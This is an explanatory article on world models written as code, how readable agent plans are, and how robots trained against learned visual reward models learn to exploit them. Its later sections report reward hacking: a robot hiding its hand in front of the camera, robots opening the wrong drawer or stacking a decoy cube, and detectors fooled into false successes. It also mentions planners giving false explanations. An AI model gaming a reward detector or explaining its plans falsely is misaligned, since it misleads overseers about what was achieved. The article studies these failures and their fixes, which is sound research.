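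Language models are also much worse at inferring some kinds of rule than others. When Aguilar Martín's recordings included contact with a wall or a stop along one dimension, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. When the obstacle was a patch on a plane, such as a disc that freezes whatever enters it, none of 156 attempts recovered the rule. The programs most often contained a straight boundary instead. In one version with more varied evidence, a three-line statistical fit found the disc from every sample, so the models failed there despite having enough data.

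Randomness also weakens the replay check. If a zombie moves away from the player one time in five, a single step away doesn't refute a law under which a step towards the player is more likely. OneLife instead adjusts each law's weight according to how probable the law made the observed outcomes. A bad law can gradually lose weight this way, but an inspector has no single counterexample to point to.

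Hidden objects make prediction harder even when nothing is random. For example, a robot cannot see what is inside a closed drawer. PatchWorld's programs keep a belief about such hidden facts, predict how an action will change it, and correct it after the next observation. Across seven text-based environments, agents that used these programs to look one step ahead succeeded in 76.4 per cent of episodes, compared with 75.7 per cent for agents that used a language model for the predictions and 74.4 per cent for agents that did not look ahead. The language model's predictions used about 64,000 tokens per task. In AlfWorld, a set of household tasks, however, looking ahead with the program reduced success from 17.5 to 6 per cent.

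Bai and colleagues also added a table of remembered observations, which made the predictions more accurate but lowered the success rate from 76.4 to 72.9 per cent. Predictions score higher for accuracy when they reproduce the exact wording of a kitchen description, but an agent choosing between two drawers only needs to know how the results would differ.

### Goals that the agent has to guess

Nobody tells an agent in ARC-AGI-3 what its goal is. The game shows only whether a level has ended in success or failure, so the agent has to write its own goal predicate. It has no positive example until its first success, and even then many predicates fit that one example.

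Suppose the kitchen robot had no instruction and only received a signal when it had done well. The first signal arrives after it opens the middle drawer without touching the glass. At least three goals are consistent with this:

> open(middle drawer)
>
> open(any drawer)
>
> open(middle drawer) ∧ intact(glass)

Opening a different drawer would test the second goal, but the robot can separate the first from the third only by breaking a glass and seeing whether it still receives the signal. A replay check cannot supply that experience. A user who can read the program can instead correct the predicate before the robot does any damage. Being able to edit the goal is more useful in a kitchen than in a game, because the user decides what counts as success in a kitchen, while the designer's code has already settled it in a game.

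An inspector also has to know what a predicate is for. Schema's agent writes targets to finish a level, reach an intermediate point or set up an experiment. It may write the same target, at(player, station), either to get energy or to test whether stations run out.

### Can people read these programs?

The programs can be fairly short. Zeng and colleagues ran Schema in MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms. After about 20,000 actions, its program had 2,012 lines, excluding comments, while a version of the agent that used prose had written 6,133 lines of notes. Schema stored general rules and reused them. It learned how ice works in one room, and almost 25,000 actions later it used the same code to plan a 38-action route through an ice maze it had never seen, with every prediction correct. One programmer could review 2,000 lines, but the agent revises them as it plays, so the review would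 soon be out of date.

Names in the code can mislead a reader. In the program that Bai and Xiong print for the two-link arm, the variable `arm.x` holds the angle of the first joint, but a reader would probably take it for a horizontal position. The name came from the format of the recordings, and the language model inferred from the data what the number meant. A replay check would not flag the name, because it doesn't affect the program's predictions. Similarly, someone who reads one of OneLife's laws without checking its weight may study a rule that has little or no effect on the model's predictions.

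Some systems have features that could help an auditor, though their designers added them mainly for the agent. In Rodionov's checked version, the agent can override the drawing code when it can't explain some detail of the picture, and the checking program reports each override as a warning. The warnings list the places where the program fits the record without explaining it. *Memento 3* (2026) keeps a rulebook in ordinary language beside the code, with entries for objects, actions, goals and unresolved alternatives. The code must reproduce all 4,096 cells of every later frame in its recordings before the planner can use it. A language model also compares the code with the rulebook, so a person who reads only the rulebook relies on that comparison being right.

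No published study appears to have tested how well people can audit a world model written as code, although *Kepler* (2026), another system for these games, has "Auditable World Models" in its subtitle. Zeng and colleagues, like Rodionov, compare their agents with human players, but neither had people read the programs, predict what the programs would do or find errors in them. The claim that code is easier to check rests on general experience with software.

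The closest evidence comes from tools that write small programs for jobs such as editing images. When several programs fit a user's examples, the tool asks questions to find out which one they want. In *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), 18 computer science students answered two kinds of question. One kind described a situation and offered a few possible results, and the other used the usual method of asking about inputs and outputs. The multiple-choice questions seem to have reduced ambiguity and mistakes.

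A similar tool could ask the kitchen robot's user whether a glass near the edge survives a fast pull, then discard the programs that fit the recordings but contradict the answer. The user would not have to read any code, but the tool could ask only about differences between programs it had already written. To test how well people check code by reading it, researchers could plant an error such as the reusable station in a working program, and compare how often people find it there and in an agent's prose notes.

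## Does a readable world model make the agent's decisions readable?

A programmer could read every line of the kitchen robot's world model, find no mistakes, and still be surprised when the robot opens the bottom drawer first. People who ask for readable decisions may want to predict the agent's next action, explain why it chose that action, or know which goal it is pursuing.

Each of these is possible without the others. Someone who has watched the robot for a week can predict that it will open the bottom drawer first without knowing why. Knowing that its goal is open(middle drawer) may not be enough to predict its route. And several goals could explain the arm's movement towards the cabinet.

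### Short rules and baffling moves

Readable rules and a known goal are not enough to make an agent's decisions readable. The rules of chess and Go are short and public, and everyone knows that the players are trying to win, but strong programs can still surprise experts. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, that surprised both Lee and the commentators, and people still discuss it as "move 37".

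AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. It uses the rules to look ahead through a tree of possible moves, and a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) shows a position in which White's queen and rooks are ready to attack an exposed king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to regroup on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

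Anyone who could predict all of AlphaZero's moves in their head could play as well as AlphaZero by making those moves. So if an agent plans better than its inspector, the inspector can't fully predict the agent's decisions without running it, however readable its world model is.

Even a well-known goal is easy to get slightly wrong. AlphaZero's training rewarded winning but not winning quickly. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes positions where AlphaZero chose a slow win, while grandmasters preferred to simplify and finish sooner. A spectator who assumed AlphaZero was trying to win as fast as possible would have predicted the wrong moves in these positions.

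### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already found many human chess concepts in the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not have. They represented a concept as a vector v in the network's internal activations. For each position, AlphaZero's search supplies a preferred line of play and some weaker lines. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations t moves into a preferred and a weaker line, the method looks for the sparsest v that satisfies

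> v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t

The vector then measures something that the preferred line has more of at every step. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Many of these vectors represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. They first trained an early version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and checked whether this helped it on unseen positions of the same kind more than training on random positions did. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because AlphaZero's games did not represent them consistently better than human games did, which left fewer than 2 per cent of the original concepts.

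Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. The anonymous results were:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
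| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the sample is small and the improvement may partly reflect learning to look for strange moves in general. A second group that studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to separate that effect from learning the concepts themselves, as a comparison with random positions did for the early version of the program.

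In one chess puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight four moves later, and is better if the black pawn is on h6 but lost if it isn't. The reason for AlphaZero's choice is easy to understand once somebody points out this line, but a reader can't tell from the rules of chess which line to look at.

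### Following a plan and checking that it is the best one

Suppose the kitchen robot has 10 possible actions and proposes a plan with 8 steps. A reader can follow the plan by checking at each step that the preconditions hold and the effects are right. But to confirm by enumeration that no other 8-step plan is better, the reader has to consider 10⁸, or 100 million, sequences, which would take more than three years at one per second. For a 10-step plan, it would take more than three centuries, even though every rule would be just as easy to read.

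Structure can shorten this work considerably. Many sequences of actions lead to the same state, so a model with 500 distinct states needs only a table of 500 numbers, each giving the fewest steps from that state to the goal. To check the table, the reader compares each state's number with those of the 10 states its actions lead to, which takes about 5,000 comparisons. Merging states this way also kept Schema's search in LS20 small.

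Sometimes a bound rules out shorter plans without a search. If the handle is 80 centimetres away and each action moves the hand at most 10 centimetres, no plan can reach it in fewer than 8 steps. A task may also divide into parts that don't affect each other, which the reader can check separately. If two four-step parts have 10,000 possible sequences each, the reader has 20,000 to check instead of 100 million. This fails if the parts interact, for example if an open drawer blocks the arm's path to the glass.

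These shortcuts are easier to find in a list of predicates than in a vector of unlabelled numbers, so structured models have an advantage here. But chess has too many positions for a table, no simple bound on how soon White can win, and pieces that affect each other across the board. AlphaZero doesn't check every alternative either. It plays the best move its network-guided search finds, so it produces no proof that the move is optimal.

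For some planning problems, a computer can produce a certificate proving that no solution exists. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) write in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* that these certificates can be quite complicated and are meant for designers and debugging tools rather than ordinary users.

### Why not the other plan?

People who ask why a robot did something often have a particular alternative in mind. A contrastive explanation compares the robot's plan with that alternative. If each plan has eight steps, the person has to follow 16 steps instead of ruling out 100 million sequences.

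*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns the user's question into an extra constraint on the planner. If the user asks why the robot didn't leave the bottom drawer shut, the planner searches again without the actions that open it. Perhaps the best plan it finds takes 12 steps instead of 8, or brings the arm within a centimetre of the glass. The answer covers every plan that leaves the drawer shut, but the user has to trust that the planner found the best of them. The user also has to know which alternative to ask about. A grandmaster would ask why AlphaZero didn't move the bishop straight to e3, but a beginner might not think of that question.

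Sometimes a plan looks odd because the user has the wrong idea of how the robot works. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, describe a Fetch robot carrying a block to another location. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move and put the block down. Tucking looks pointless to a user who doesn't know that the robot can topple over if it moves with its arm out. The explanation makes a single correction to the user's model by adding that moving requires a tucked arm.

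In general, model reconciliation looks for the smallest set of corrections after which the robot's plan is the best plan in the person's model too:

> cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model = lowest cost of any plan in the corrected model

The smallest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose they find out that the robot must also crouch before it moves, but not that tucking the arm makes it crouch. They would then expect a separate crouching step, and the plan would look wrong again. A more robust explanation includes both facts, so that no further correction can make the plan look worse than an alternative.

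In tests on three standard planning domains, Chakraborti and colleagues simulated the person by deleting random parts of the robot's model. In two of the domains, the models differed in 10 places, but the shortest complete explanation needed only one to three corrections. In the third, the models differed in five places and the explanation needed four or five corrections. Finding these explanations can be slow. For one problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

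These experiments involved no people and assumed the robot knew exactly what the person believed. The 2020 survey cites later user studies in which participants drew the right conclusions about plans from such explanations. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a version that works for several possible user models when the robot doesn't know which is right.

The method also assumes that a person with the right model can plan as well as the robot. In chess, AlphaZero and a grandmaster have the same rules, so there is nothing to correct and the shortest explanation is empty, but the queen's retreat is still baffling. The survey treats this as a separate problem, "inference reconciliation", in which the user has the right model but less computing ability than the robot. Its remedies include answering questions about particular alternatives and simplifying the model.

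An explanation can also succeed without being true. Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that agree with the robot's own model. They point out that a planner could otherwise generate false explanations that make its plan look best.

### Decision rules written as code

If the search is too long to explain, a designer can replace it with a short program that chooses actions directly. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the source code of various simulated environments to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra. Codex read the code, wrote controllers, and tested and revised them. The finished controllers ran without a language model and received the same observations as agents trained by reinforcement learning.

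The main tests used 16 tasks, four each from StarCraft battles, coordination between moving particles, grid navigation, and simulated landing and walking. The controllers beat standard reinforcement learning without a world model on 15 of them. They also needed much less experience. In one grid task, the coding agent reached an 80 per cent success rate after 1,789 steps, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3, which learns a world model. But DreamerV3 did better on both walking tasks. When the coding agent had only recorded data, it did well on mazes and kitchen tasks but worse than several other methods on simulated running and controlling a robotic hand.

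Zhang and colleagues also repeated the 16 tasks without giving the agent the source code. Some of the average scores were:

| Task | Reinforcement learning | Coding agent without source | Coding agent with source |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, four battles (% won) | 42.7 | 91.5 | 96.2 |
| Grid navigation, four tasks (% solved) | 28.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Landing in wind (return) | 148.4 | 280.8 | 277.6 |
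| Walking on easy ground (return) | 208.8 | 236.0 | 295.6 |

The agent did better with the source code on eight of the 16 tasks, better without it on three and equally well on five. It could try out its controllers in up to 1,600 episodes per task, which often made up for not seeing the code. Access to the code mattered more when the agent had only recordings. With a kitchen dataset that contained few complete successes, access raised the share of episodes in which the controller finished all four tasks from 3 to 92 per cent.

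These scores show that a readable world model can help an agent write a good policy. Whether people can read the policy is a separate question, which Zhang and colleagues addressed by going through some of the code themselves. In one StarCraft battle, units called Stalkers shoot from a distance and Zealots fight at close range. A Stalker retreats when the nearest visible enemy Zealot is within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 if the Stalker fired fewer than four steps ago. A Zealot attacks the enemy Stalker with the lowest score on this formula:

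> 0.2 · health + 0.1 · shields + 2 · distance / 9

Health and shields are fractions of their maximum, and distance is in map units. Since all the Zealots use the same formula, they often pick the same target without communicating. Health and shields together contribute at most 0.3, so a reader can work out that a Zealot always prefers an enemy more than 1.35 map units closer, however badly damaged the other one is, even though the code doesn't state this.

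This works very well for prediction, because a reader can calculate what a unit will do from what it observes. The code also explains the action in one sense, because it shows which condition triggered the retreat, just as the decision tree for Pong showed that the agent was following the enemy's paddle. But it doesn't show why the threshold is 2.8 and not 3.5. The coding agent chose 2.8 before the battle, and the finished program doesn't include the alternatives it considered.

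A record of revisions can supply some of the missing reasons. When an early controller for the two-legged walker kept falling over, the coding agent lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules, which let the walker switch legs sooner. The final code contains only the value 0.22, so an inspector would need the earlier version and the record of the falls to understand why it was chosen.

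Some policies written as code are not readable rules. For a simulated running robot, the agent used kernel regression, which chooses an action by comparing the current state with recorded ones. The version built from the smallest dataset used 10,000 recorded steps. A programmer could understand the formula in a few minutes and still be unable to predict the robot's next action.

### Do people catch more mistakes when they can see the rules?

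Zhang and colleagues are experts who chose which rules to discuss. The best evidence on how ordinary users cope with a transparent model comes from a simpler problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with help from a statistical model. (One experiment scaled the prices down to typical American levels.)

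The model predicted an apartment's price by adding up a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 for every bathroom. Some participants saw these amounts, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but all versions gave the same rounded predictions for the apartments in the main comparisons. Any differences between the groups therefore came from how the experimenters presented the model.

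People who saw the amounts in the two-feature model predicted its output best. Those who saw all eight amounts did worst, even compared with people who saw none. Participants were no more likely to follow the simple transparent model than the eight-feature model with hidden amounts, although following either one would have improved their estimates.

To test whether people noticed mistakes, the experimenters included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price, making it far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the amounts stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth experiment, except among people who saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual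 combination of rooms.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. But when designing the test, the researchers had used the same numbers to see that the model would overvalue bathrooms. Transparency therefore helped them find a flaw, but hindered people who were trying to estimate a price.

A world model is more complicated than a list of prices, and the participants were neither programmers nor trained inspectors, so the results may not apply to world models. They still suggest how to present a readable model to the kitchen robot's user. The robot could warn the user when a situation is unusual, and ask what they expect to happen before showing its own prediction. It could also hide the full list of predicates until the user asks for it.

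### When a language model chooses the target

When a language model chooses the planner's targets, as in Schema, some of the reasons for a decision lie outside the readable program. Suppose the language model first gives the kitchen planner the target on(glass, sideboard), then sets open(middle drawer) only after the robot has moved the glass. An inspector can read the planner's route to the sideboard and perhaps confirm that no shorter one exists. But nothing in the world model or the plan shows why the language model wanted the glass there. It may have been trying to protect the glass, make room for the arm, or test the robot's grip.

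The language model could add a comment that gives a reason, but the planner ignores comments, so it would produce the same plan whether or not the comment was accurate.

A contrastive test provides better evidence. The inspector can remove the target, have the planner go straight for the drawer and compare the two plans. If the direct plan has a 30 per cent chance of breaking the glass, that is a good reason to move it first, but may not be why the language model chose that target. To find out, the inspector could try situations in which the possible reasons call for different targets. For example, if the glass is already safe but in the arm's way, a language model that chooses targets only to protect the glass should leave it where it is.

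## What happens when an agent optimises a learned detector of its goal?

Even if an inspector has read the kitchen robot's world model, goal and plan and found no mistakes, the robot still has to determine from camera images whether its goal, open(middle drawer), is true. In a simulator, one line of code can read the drawer's position, but a real drawer has no such readout. Somebody could fit a switch to one cabinet, but not to every object that a user might mention. Engineers also write rules by hand, such as tracking coloured pixels in part of an image to tell whether an object is in place, but Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) call such rules fragile in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. Most robots therefore need a learned detector. If its output also serves as the reward, researchers call it a visual reward model.

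Developers usually test a detector on recordings made before the agent trains against it. Suppose the robot has 1,000 possible plans. Ten of them open the drawer, and five others leave it shut but fool the detector. The detector classifies 99.5 per cent of the plans correctly. But a planner that looks for plans the detector approves will find only 15, and five of those leave the drawer shut. If fooling the detector takes less effort than opening the drawer, the planner will choose one of those five every time. Lukas Fluri and others state the general point in the title of a 2025 paper: low training error does not guarantee low regret (the shortfall from the best policy).

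Detector errors also caused problems for the robots that mistook pyrite for gold and the Skiing agents whose detector mistook trees for the player. Those agents didn't earn reward from the errors, but an agent that does will learn to repeat them.

### A hand in front of the camera

The best-known early case is from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on goals that people expressed by comparing pairs of short clips. The method worked for Atari games and simulated robots. But according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, one robot that had to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way* that the evaluators saw the scene from a single angle. OpenAI solved the problem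 by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

In this case people made the mistake, so a network that predicted their judgements perfectly would have made it too. Other researchers train a success classifier, a network that learns to tell finished tasks from unfinished ones, and use its output as the reward. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites 2018 work by Justin Fu and others as an early example.

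### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues study a failure that is harder to notice, because the robot also gets better at its task. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet at least 54 millimetres. The drawer above it started partly open. They counted an attempt as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer out more than 20 millimetres further.

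The reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots, which takes eight video frames and an instruction and returns a probability of success. Five policies trained on it for 5,040 attempts each. For comparison, five others trained on the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened. Luo and colleagues also trained three policies on RoboReward-8B, a model from Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, and three with the procedure that Robometer's developers published. That procedure charges the robot for each step, pays for predicted progress, and ends the attempt once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. These are the average results over 512 test attempts per policy:

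| Reward used in training | Success (%) | Wrong-drawer failure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 |
| Robometer, published procedure | 22.9 | 25.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1 | 25.7 |
| True position of the drawer | 31.1 | 15.7 |

Training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed the added failures. Training on the true position raised success slightly more and barely changed the rate of wrong-drawer failures, so the problem was the reward, not the task or the training method.

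In the experiment with another initial policy and drawer layout, most of the new successes and wrong-drawer failures came from attempts that had achieved little before training. Five Robometer policies each repeated the same 512 attempts as the initial policy. Of the attempts that had achieved little, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Another 45 attempts went from success to wrong-drawer failure, and 50 went from wrong-drawer failure to success.

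The problem also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues built a cabinet to match the simulated one and ran the policies on a Franka Research 3 arm without further training, with 120 trials for each kind of reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer, and to 10.0 per cent after training on the true position. Success rose from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent with Robometer and to 20.0 per cent with the true position. The two rates of wrong-drawer failure after training differ by 14.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is much clearer than its size.

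### How the detector passed its test

AUROC, a common measure of a detector, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the initial policy's attempts, but only 0.539 when the failures were all wrong-drawer failures.

The first figure hides the second because most failures were easy to recognise. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-drawer failures, and in the other 352 the robot usually made little progress. Robometer's AUROC against those 352 was .914, and the overall figure is a weighted average:

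> (72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850

If Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the first term would be zero and the overall AUROC would still be .76.

Luo and colleagues then rescored the same kind of videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero, so Robometer responded to the type of task. But with "open the top drawer", videos of the robot opening the middle drawer averaged .747, higher than the .602 average for videos of it opening the top drawer. Robometer responded to the word "drawer" but not reliably to "top" or "middle". Subtracting the score for the wrong instruction from the score for the right one made the ranking worse.

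### Which outcomes become more common?

Many training methods limit how far a policy can move from its starting point. A standard way to do this is to subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how much the new distribution of attempts, p, differs from the original one, p₀. Training then tries to maximise

> Σ p(τ) r(τ) − β Σ p(τ) log(p(τ)/p₀(τ))

where τ is a complete attempt, r(τ) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one attempt to another can't increase the total. So r(τ) − β log(p(τ)/p₀(τ)) has to be the same for every attempt, which gives

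> p(τ) ∝ p₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

Each attempt keeps its original probability, reweighted by the exponential of its reward. When β is large, optimisation is weak and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The share of attempts with outcome c is then roughly

> p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · [1 + (mean reward for c − mean reward for all attempts)/β]

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the mean for all attempts. In the drawer experiment, Robometer's mean score was .64 for successes, .61 for wrong-drawer failures and .32 for all attempts. The remaining failures, in which little happened, must have averaged about .18. Successes and wrong-drawer failures were above the overall mean by similar amounts (.32 and .29), so both should become more common at the expense of the remaining failures.

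If β were 0.5 and every attempt scored exactly the mean for its outcome, successes would rise from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent, while other failures would fall from 69 to 47 per cent. Wrong-drawer failures can increase even if the detector doesn't score the wrong drawer above the right one.

Luo and colleagues did the calculation with the actual scores, choosing β to match the rise in reward during training. The calculation predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Over eight training runs (the original five and three repeats), the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula only accounts for changes in how often existing behaviour occurs, but training can also produce new behaviour, so an exact match would be surprising.

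Stronger optimisation depends on the highest scores instead of the averages. Among about 21,000 attempts from the study with the other initial policy, 13 of the 16 that scored highest on Robometer were wrong-drawer failures. In a separate experiment, the robot could learn only which of 24 fixed noise patterns to feed into its policy. Out of 64 attempts, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 in one run and from 14 to 53 in another, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. A falling success rate would alert a developer, but the milder case, where success and the wrong behaviour rise together, is easier to miss.

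### Two red cubes

"Above average" must mean above the average of the outcomes that compete with each other. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt. In Luo and colleagues' second task, a robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red beside it. The initial policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy usually replaced stacking the right cube, rather than some other outcome.

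Robometer scored stacks higher when they were made with the cube in one particular position, whichever cube that was. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted, before training, that the policy would learn to stack the decoy when it was in that position. The share of wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent. When they swapped the two cubes, the share fell from 18 per cent to zero and task success rose above 80 per cent. The detector was the same in both cases, so no test of the detector alone could have distinguished them.

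The prediction requires some knowledge of how the policy chooses. In another version, some scenes had a blue decoy and others a near-red one. The right cube's share of stacks rose by 52 points in the near-red scenes, although applying the rule separately to each colour predicts a fall. Luo and colleagues had predicted the rise because they knew that the policy chose one position for both colours, and Robometer's scores favoured the right cube's position when they pooled the scenes.

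### A check before training

A developer can use the same rule to test a detector. They run the initial policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score every attempt with the detector. If the wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 attempts for this test, at most a tenth of the number in one training run. Its predictions were correct in all nine studies where they tried it, and they had made seven of those predictions before training.

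It would also have worked on the physical robot, where a person can label outcomes by watching videos. On the initial policy's trials, Robometer's mean score was .59 for wrong-drawer failures and .10 overall.

The check only covers failures that somebody has thought to label and that the initial policy produces at least occasionally. If a robot never blocks its camera before training, there are no examples of that failure to score.

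### Putting the other drawers back

Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward. After each simulated attempt, they copied the simulator's state and, in the copy, put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started. They then rendered the video frames again and gave them to the same detector. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new frames showed the robot beside a closed middle drawer, with the upper drawer back in its original position.

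On the initial policy's attempts, this lowered the mean score for wrong-drawer failures from .61 to .19, below the new overall mean of .27. Successes still averaged .61. With policies trained on the repaired reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points, almost the same as with policies trained on the true position. In the stacking task, wrong stacks fell from 20 per cent to zero and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the physical robot, the wrong-drawer failure rate was 10.8 per cent, compared with 24.2 per cent for policies trained on unmodified Robometer scores.

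Two control experiments help explain the result. In the first, rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not fix the problem, so the reset itself made the difference. The second used a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre. The initial policy had moved another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and training on the rule cut the number of successes to 25.

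The repair needs an explicit list of objects and their positions, and a way to tell which of them the instruction refers to. Robometer and the policy both still work from images, so a structured state can improve training even if the finished robot doesn't have one. But a simulator that can close the upper drawer can also measure how far the middle one is open, and Luo and colleagues found that this measure worked as well. The repair is useful mainly when a simulator contains many tasks and nobody wants to write a success test for each one. It can't run in a real kitchen, because nobody can rewind the scene there.

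As with the path-specific objectives for recommenders, the reset gives the robot no reason to protect the things that the reset leaves out of the reward. If the user asks only for an open drawer and the robot knocks over a glass, the simulator would stand the glass up again before scoring the attempt, so the robot would lose no reward for knocking it over.

### Generous and strict detectors

Other studies from 2026 found detectors that reward many kinds of failure. Gumbsch and colleagues used Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, to detect whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut onto a peg. The predicted reward rose during training while true success stayed at zero. The model often signalled success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut.

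*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on 40 tasks, most of them simulated. Each robot started with random movements and got no reward except the detector's. The paper's own detector, also called SOLE-R1, describes what has changed at each step before it estimates progress. Robots trained with it succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks. Robots trained with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the detector did so on 7 tasks, and those trained with Google's Gemini on 5. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5 and the Gemini model used.

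For each task, Schroeder and colleagues compared the progress the detector reported with the robot's actual progress. High reported progress with little actual progress indicates reward hacking, and this was the usual pattern with GPT-5 and Gemini. After reviewing 100 attempts by hand, they attributed 42 per cent of GPT-5's failures to reports of success that the images contradicted, compared with 9 per cent of SOLE-R1's. Some detectors mistakenly classified hidden objects as lifted, and the robots learned to arrange the view to produce that error, much like the hand in front of the camera nine years earlier.

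SOLE-R1 more often failed by being too strict. It missed brief events such as a latch releasing, or gave low scores when it couldn't detect whether the gripper held an object. The robot then hovered near the object or tapped a handle repeatedly, because nothing it did earned noticeably more reward. A strict detector is safer to optimise, but a robot may learn nothing from it.

### Does accuracy still matter?

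Lee and colleagues give the best evidence that ordinary accuracy is useful. They tested reward models at various stages of training on three simulated tasks, and found a correlation of .83 between a model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the success of robots trained with it. They also trained a real arm on two tasks, starting from a policy that already succeeded occasionally:

| Reward | Toy moved onto towel (%) | Drawer opened (%) |
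|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward-8B | 50 | 80 |
| Human judgement | 75 | 90 |

RoboReward-8B was also the more accurate of the two models on Lee and colleagues' benchmark of real robot videos.

This is consistent with the two-drawer results, where RoboReward-8B also raised success, by 5.9 points, but raised wrong-drawer failures by 11.6 points. Accuracy can predict how much a robot will improve at its task without predicting what else it will learn. To predict that, a developer has to measure the other outcomes separately. Across Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments with the 24 noise patterns, the later change in wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of .80 with the gap between those failures' mean score and the overall mean, but only .10 with the AUROC for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures.

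### Thresholds, ensembles and harder examples

One defence is to require more confidence before counting an attempt as a success. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that trains partly in a learned world model that generates video. A vision-language model selects the generated attempts that succeed, and the robot's policy learns to imitate them. When the vision-language model gave a plain yes or no, it accepted 8 out of 18 failures. Accepting an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the number of false successes.

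The world model also predicted success too often. After further training on expert demonstrations alone, it predicted success in 11 of 20 clips where the real robot had failed. Adding recordings of the robot's own attempts, including failures, reduced this to 1 of 20. Over two rounds of training, the robot's average success rate on five kinds of task rose from 46 to 87 per cent, compared with 75 per cent when it learned only from successful real attempts.

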